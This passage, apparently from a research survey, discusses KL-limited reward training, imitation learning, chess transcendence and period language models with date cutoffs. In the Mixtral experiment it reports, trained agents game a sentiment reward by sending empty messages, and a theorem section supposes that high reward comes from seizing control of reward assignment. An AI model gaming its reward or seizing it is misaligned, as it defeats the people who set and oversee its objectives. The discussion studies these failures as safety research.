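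The leak rate $\varepsilon$ here is $2^{-\Delta}$. It comes from the fact that nobody's past behaviour proves what they will do in a new situation, not from the weak training penalty on rare leaks, since this imitator is as good as a predictor can be. More data hardly helps, because some simple events will still never have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

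The theorem shows that behaviour with nearly maximal reward is easy to reach. The conclusion that this behaviour is dangerous depends on a separate assumption, that an agent could get such reward only by seizing control of how people assign it. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that can't exist on a real computer. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and argue that its failure should worry people who build ever more careful predictors.

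They also compare KL divergence with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Total variation distance is a much worse constraint. A limit of 1 per cent would let an agent shift 1 per cent of its probability to something the person would never do, even if the imitator were perfect. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

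### A teacher who learns to be silent

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight base model. One copy played a student in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model played the teacher. A small program rated the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward when the ratings were more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of the usual per-token penalty, which they found hard to tune.

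The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student tends to send an empty message back, which the program rates as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, and continuing it then used very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could not guarantee the pattern but produced it fairly often. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of transcript comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

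Longer conversations did not weaken the effect. The same total budget meant less divergence per token, but the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter conversations, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent routinely produce a pattern that the base model produces once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's worries with repeated silence, so they infer that the agent is further from real people than from the model of them. They did not count blank turns in real transcripts, and badly formatted web pages may contain many. They also left out one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the results describe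 agents that optimized successfully.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that matters most for leakage, that reward training can make rare behaviour unlike the person's routine, with a small, mostly one-off penalty. It doesn't test whether high-reward behaviour is simple in general, and the behaviour it studied was silence rather than the use of leaked knowledge. The same arithmetic would apply if a base model sometimes used later knowledge and the reward favoured accurate letters, but nobody appears to have run that experiment.

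### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

Suppose three models are still plausible. The first assigns a probability of 60 per cent to sending a report, 40 to revising it and 0 to deleting it. The second assigns 50, 50 and 0, and the third assigns 40, 50 and 10. The imitator uses the lowest of the three probabilities for each action, so it sends the report 40 per cent of the time, revises it 40 per cent of the time and never deletes it on its own. It asks for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time. An imitator that averaged the three models equally would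 delete the report about 3 per cent of the time, because the third model assigns deletion a probability of 10 per cent.

If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, which is the ratio limit with $c=1$. So an agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the real person, and it can't do anything the person would never do. The budget restricts very rare actions less. Within 10 nats of the real person, an agent could still take an action about half the time even if the person takes it only once in a billion times.

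An imitator that asks for help needs a human available to answer. In a toy example, an imitator at a travel agency chose restaurants for three fussy clients, considering about half a million possible models of the human agent it was learning from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average. Only about three eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of its recommendations.

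The general guarantee is weaker than that example suggests. The cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, which forces the probability towards zero but doesn't limit the total number of questions. For example, the probability at step $t$ could be $1/\sqrt t$, which would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and a total that keeps growing without limit. To make the true model more likely to stay in the set, designers have to admit less probable models, which increases disagreement and therefore the number of questions.

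Asking the author for advice may be impractical when the author is simulated. The Berlin physicist is dead, and a research team of 2050 doesn't exist yet, so an imitator that needed their advice could only refuse to continue. The guarantee also depends on the examples coming from the author. If one in ten of the letters is by a novelist, the imitator will learn to stay within the limits of a group that includes novelists.

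No one knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Comparing several separately trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They add that any method that keeps an agent from behaving in radically inhuman ways may also limit its usefulness.

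Their warning is about reward training on top of imitation. Two of them, Cohen and Hutter, regard imitation alone as much less dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments that it might.

### Better than every author, without a leak

A model can exceed the ability limit even if it has learned only what the people who produced its training data knew. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small chess models from scratch on games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models saw only the moves and results, not the ratings or the rules. The training data contained only the remaining players' games, so nothing better than those games could leak.

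What changed the models' strength was the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. In the usual form, a temperature of $\tau$ replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of $\tau=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the best move has a probability of 40 per cent and two blunders have 30 per cent each, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the best move's probability to 47 per cent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 90 per cent.

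At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first model nearer 1450. Even 1450 is 450 points above the best player in that model's data, and a player with a 450-point advantage can expect to score about 93 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that lowering the temperature was necessary under their assumptions. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator reproduces the mix of choices made by the people it imitates, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't be higher than the best person's. At a low temperature, it takes something like a majority vote, as in the earlier example of beginners' chess moves. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways, so the vote filters out the blunders.

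The details fit this account. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked first from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model improved by avoiding errors where they mattered, not by playing brilliantly throughout.

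A weak player might often choose any one of these moves, but would almost never play all of them in one game. The model made an average of 38 moves per game. If the most probable move had a 40 per cent chance each time, a player who picked moves at random, in the proportions that humans play them, would pick it 38 times in a row about once in $10^{15}$ games. A reader who checks individual moves, or individual sentences of a letter, would find nothing beyond the author's ability.

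The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed their level. Zhang and colleagues think its data were not diverse enough, and in common positions the players' choices did vary less as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000 player is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1500 and 2000 players. Players at 1500 may share misunderstandings, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the voters make. If so, voting would stop helping once the players were good enough, though three models are too few to establish this.

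A user can preserve the ability limit by sampling at a temperature of 1 and accepting the blunders, but anyone who wants useful work from a simulated researcher has a strong incentive to lower the temperature and reduce them.

Later work found that this safeguard depends on all the authors writing about the same topics equally often. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers experts who write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a physicist each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 per cent in the other's, and each field gets 95 per cent of its text from its own expert. A model that imitates this mixture at a temperature of 1 will answer about 86 per cent of questions correctly in each field, whereas each expert averages 50 per cent across the two.

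Abreu and colleagues tested this and two related effects with invented facts about fictional people and places, which the model couldn't have learned elsewhere. In the voting test, each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such experts answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, the models stayed close to their experts' level. When experts wrote mainly about their own specialities, a model could learn nearly all the facts from enough experts, even if each knew only 1 per cent.

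A model trained purely to imitate people might become more capable than they are, although Hubinger and colleagues saw no reason to expect this. Two reasons it might are voting and the pooling of specialities, which both apply when a simulated author stands for a group. For example, a prompt that fits thousands of physicists in 1900 may return their combined judgment, which would be better than most of their individual judgments.

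In the hardest test, each question combined two facts known to different experts, such as who founded a company and where that person was born, so no single expert could have answered it. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37 per cent, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60 per cent.

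Joining facts this way exceeds the knowledge limit for a single author but not for the group, because every fact came from someone in it. In 1900, the pieces of a discovery could also be spread across people who had never met. Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces had been in print since 1868 and Le Verrier's figures for Mercury since 1859, although Einstein needed much more than these to develop general relativity. The max-human ceiling allows such combinations, since a group of specialists could make them by talking to one another. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of wholly new skills from their account, and Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

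## Keeping later text out of training

Selection and reward training can make a rare output common, but they can't bring out a fact that was never in the training data unless the model works it out or guesses it. Developers can therefore set a knowledge limit by building a period model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2023. Researchers who test forecasts on old data also needed this limit, because a model that connects "Enron" with "bankrupt" can't fairly judge the company's earlier accounts. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced period models for this reason.

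He, Lv and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis built the ChronoGPT family for the same purpose in finance. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes several such families, with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, about 100 billion tokens per year and at most 4 billion parameters. Other projects now use much earlier cutoffs.

### Choosing a date and enforcing it

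The largest of the models trained on older text is Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens from English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose a cutoff at the end of 1930 because older works are out of copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues ended the training text for their model, TypewriterLM, at 1913, the year before the First World War. It has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries.

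Enforcing the date is harder than choosing it. TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a likely source, a serial on American mineral resources that began in 1882. A library record gives the year of printing for a book, but for a serial it may give the year of the first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model probably learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in the same way, from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

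Old books also pick up later text. Editors add introductions and footnotes, libraries stamp the pages, and scanning firms leave notices. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model of nineteenth-century London English, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". For Talkie-1930, Levine and colleagues wrote a program that checks the short word sequences in each document and removes documents that look anachronistic, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger model also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

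A filter of this kind works best on explicit leakage. If an editor in 1950 added a footnote to an 1890 textbook calling the ether a mistake, the filter could miss it because no phrase in the footnote would look modern. Even if only one in every 10,000 tokens that passed a filter came from later text, TypewriterLM's training text would contain 5.4 million later tokens, or about 50 books' worth.

Another problem is that computers misread old print in scanned pages. Levine and colleagues compared models trained with equal computing power on the same pre-1931 texts. A model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription systems, built on modern AI models, are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts, so the team is building its own.

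### Teaching a period model to answer questions

Developers usually use examples written by present-day people or other AI models to teach a base model to answer questions. Such examples would bring modern knowledge and habits back into a period model. Levine and colleagues instead took old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and turned their contents into requests and replies.

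These were not enough, so Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers and trained the model towards the higher-graded ones. The average grade on test prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used selected conversations between Talkie-1930 and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles.

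A grader who picks the better of two answers passes on at most one bit of information per choice, so grading is a slow way to teach a model who won an election but a much better way to teach it a writing style. The listicles matter for the proposals of Hubinger and colleagues because the early cutoff was supposed to leave only human authors, but a modern AI's preferences still influenced the training.

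Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Every answer in their training examples comes from a text written before 1914 and may contain only words and numbers from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. The researchers then trained the period model to write questions itself. After another modern model removed the incoherent pairs, 287,860 remained. Modern models still chose which examples to keep, but they wrote none of the answers.

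The strictness hurt performance surprisingly little. In paired comparisons, the two versions of TypewriterLM won 46.5 and 42.0 per cent of the time against GPT-1900, a smaller period model trained on answers that modern models wrote freely.

### How much got through

Luo and colleagues measured contamination by describing historical events to each model and asking what had happened and in which year. They used 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025 that a modern model could identify. In the percentages below, an answer counts as knowledge if it added anything correct and specific to the question's description.

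| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cutoff | Known events before cutoff | Known events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column amounts to about seven events for TypewriterLM and nine for Talkie-1930. When the answer also had to give the right year, TypewriterLM got one later event right and Talkie-1930 got none.

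These figures understate the leakage, because the models also fail to recognize most events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM recognized only 20.3 per cent of those earlier events, compared with 0.6 per cent of later ones. If it recognizes later events at the same rate as earlier ones when they are in its training data, then about 3 per cent of them were there (0.6 divided by 20.3). The same calculation gives a little under 2 per cent for Talkie-1930. The true shares would be higher if stray later text mentions each event less often than the main collection does, which is probably the case, and lower if some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

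Contamination may also go unnoticed until after instruction tuning. Before tuning, Talkie-1930 recognized 8.8 per cent of events from before its training cutoff and 0.3 per cent of later ones, and tuning raised both figures. Tuning may have brought out later facts that were already in the model, or the modern grader and the conversations with Claude used in tuning may have added some.

The event test seems to miss a good deal. It found almost no sign of text from after 1900 in GPT-1900, but the standard base model's data include some, according to the maker's page for a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. If that text dates from just after 1900, it may cover few of the events on the test's list, but it could still matter to someone simulating a physicist of 1900.

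Another test measures how surprising a model finds a description of an event, in bits per byte of text:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2\times\text{length in bytes}}$$

Talkie-1930's average surprisal rose from 1.14 for events before its cutoff to 1.61 for events after it, an increase of 41 per cent. The increase was 42 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, although the list contained only 38 events after that cutoff. TypewriterLM's increase was 30 per cent.

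A rise in surprise may only reflect unfamiliar vocabulary. A model with a 1930 cutoff would find a sentence about a satellite launch surprising even if its training data had somehow included the fact that the launch would succeed. When Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, surprise rose most for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. The 1930s and 1940s may have been less surprising because life had changed less by then, or because the training data contained some text from those decades.

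Two other projects are harder to judge. daily.dev describes Ranke-4B, a University of Zurich family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Luo and colleagues did not include it in their event test, but they did test TimeCapsuleLLM, which recognized 0.5 per cent of the earlier events and none of the later ones. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, the student Hayk Grigorian built TimeCapsuleLLM from 90 gigabytes of text published in London from 1800 to 1875. The magazine calls it a hobby project whose output isn't consistently coherent. A model this weak can't reveal much later knowledge even if its training data contains some, so its score is not evidence that later text was kept out.

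### The price in ability

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, random guessing scores 25 per cent. TypewriterLM scored 36.1 and Talkie-1930 scored 49.8. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth of Talkie-1930's parameters, scored 48.8. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 65.9.

Part of this gap comes from the test's modern prose. When Luo and colleagues had suitable questions rewritten in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM improved from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent and the modern Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Qwen3-4B still scored slightly higher than Talkie-1930, which is more than three times its size and scored 52.3.

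For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie-1930 on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The two did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic, but the twin did better on average, especially in tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect bad transcriptions and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

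Better scanning can recover some of that loss, but the supply of old text is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A period model with a 1930 cutoff is therefore unlikely to help with AI safety research in the way Hubinger and colleagues wanted. A 2015 cutoff would leave much more text, but the model would also have much later knowledge.

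A period model may also know less than the person it simulates. The Berlin physicist read German journals, whereas TypewriterLM has no non-English sources and Talkie-1930 has few. Some of the mathematics that Einstein later used appeared around 1900 in French, in a German journal. A letter from either model could stay within the knowledge limit and still be a poor guide to what a well-read Berlin physicist would have written. Surviving print also overrepresents educated people, although this matters less when simulating a physicist than when simulating a docker.

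### Removing a subject instead of a period

Filtering out one subject reduces a model's abilities much less than filtering out a century of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone make biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did worse on questions about that subject but showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

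The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood. This is encouraging for a developer who plans to train a limited model further. But a model might learn a single fact, such as the result of an eclipse expedition, from just one of the many documents it would need to learn a body of expertise.

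The gap closed much more easily when the missing information was in the prompt, as it would be if the model could use a search tool. The filtered models lacked that knowledge but still had the general ability to read a technical text and apply it.

The equivalent for the physicist would be to remove physics after 1900 from a modern collection and keep everything else. That would probably be harder than removing dangerous biology, because general relativity also appears in biographies, films, school lessons and explanations of satellite navigation. A model can learn from any of these that Newton's law needed changing, which is enough to improve the physicist's chances of explaining Mercury's orbit.

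### What missing text does not limit

Period models can also use later information from a prompt. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved a few of the problems when given 100 attempts at each. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

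The period models' correct programs were all single simple lines or small changes to an example, and the modern models did far better. Still, the period models wrote correct programs in Python, a language that didn't exist in 1930. Their performance also rose slowly but steadily with the amount of training, so they should get better at picking up later material from a prompt as they grow.

A period model might also go beyond its date without help from later text, by combining ideas that no single person had put together. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an extreme test of this, in which an AI system is given everything known before 1911 to see whether it arrives at the general relativity of 1915 (*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, 2026). The model would start from Einstein's own first steps, because what was known before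 1911 includes special relativity and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names Machina Mirabilis, the project behind GPT-1900, as a recent attempt. According to the maker's page *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the project's physics reasoning models build on a version trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Planck introduced his energy quanta in December 1900, so a model that proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts might be repeating him. A 1905 cutoff would be strict enough for general relativity. The project also has a separate series that uses only text from before 1900 and ends with reinforcement learning for discovery. Whoever sets the reward for that series must avoid giving points for resemblance to the theory they know is right.

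No published test appears to show a period model deriving general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof, but have no mechanism for inventing a new explanatory hypothesis. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had so few observations to go on. If Zahavy is right, keeping later theories out of the training data also keeps them out of the output. Current period models can't settle whether he is right, because they are so weak that their failure is little evidence for his view.

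A success would also be hard to interpret. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that new discoveries and false inventions both come from beyond the training data and cannot be cleanly separated. Suppose a period model writes 1,000 theories of gravity and one of them resembles Einstein's. A physicist today can pick it out only by using later knowledge, so a physicist in 1911 would have had no way to tell which theory to believe.

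Instead of using a period model, testers might disguise the question for a modern one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with an open-weight model of 20 billion parameters. In each of five cases, three from the history of science and two constructed for comparison, the model had to choose which of two proposals reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right in 87 per cent of 60 trials when the cases had their usual names and in 48 per cent when neutral labels replaced them. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

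Memory of the history probably explains some of that drop, but not all of it. Accuracy also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent, on the two constructed cases, which have no history to remember, so the names must have helped in some other way. The disguise failed completely for relativity, where the model chose correctly every time because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognizable whatever the letters stand for. Testing whether a model could have found relativity will therefore require a model that has never read about it.

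### A period model as a control

Testing whether a modern model can write as if it were 1930 requires a standard for what true ignorance looks like, and a period model could provide one. Both models would forecast the same old questions, the modern one from a page of a 1930 newspaper. If $B$ is the average Brier score, where lower is better, then

$$B_{\text{period}}-B_{\text{modern}}=\text{gain from leakage}+\text{gain from greater ability}$$

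If the modern model would forecast at least as well as the period model even without leaked knowledge, the difference between their scores is an upper bound on the gain from leakage. For example, if the period model scored 0.24 and the modern one 0.17, leakage could account for at most 0.07. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses similar reasoning when it treats the accuracy of its period models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable without leakage.

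To narrow this down, a tester needs models that differ as little as possible except in the dates of their training text. Talkie-1930 and its modern twin, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers for controlled comparisons, are a good start. Both are available as base models, so a tester could also use them to run a small version of the missing test of whether base models leak when they continue a real document.

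The twin still has the advantage of cleaner and more varied training text. A tester could estimate that advantage with questions whose answers neither model can have read, such as whether ships in an undigitized harbour log arrived on time. If the twin was 0.04 better on those questions and 0.07 better on the newspaper questions, about 0.03 would be attributable to leakage. Any later text in Talkie-1930's training data would shrink the difference between the models and make the twin seem to know less than it did.

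The Ranke-4B family might provide an even closer match. Its models with 1933 and 1939 cutoffs have the same size and makers, and differ mainly by six years of text. A tester could give both the same newspaper page from 1933 and compare their forecasts of a 1936 election. The 1939 model has probably read the result, but the 1933 model can't have unless its data are contaminated. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) takes this approach in economics by treating the training cutoff of the model that reads a text as the variable under test.

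These comparisons would show how small models handle a past date, but leakage may change with scale, since larger models have memorized more and may also be better at telling authors apart. No period model of 1930 matches the strongest models of 2026, and too little text survives to train one.
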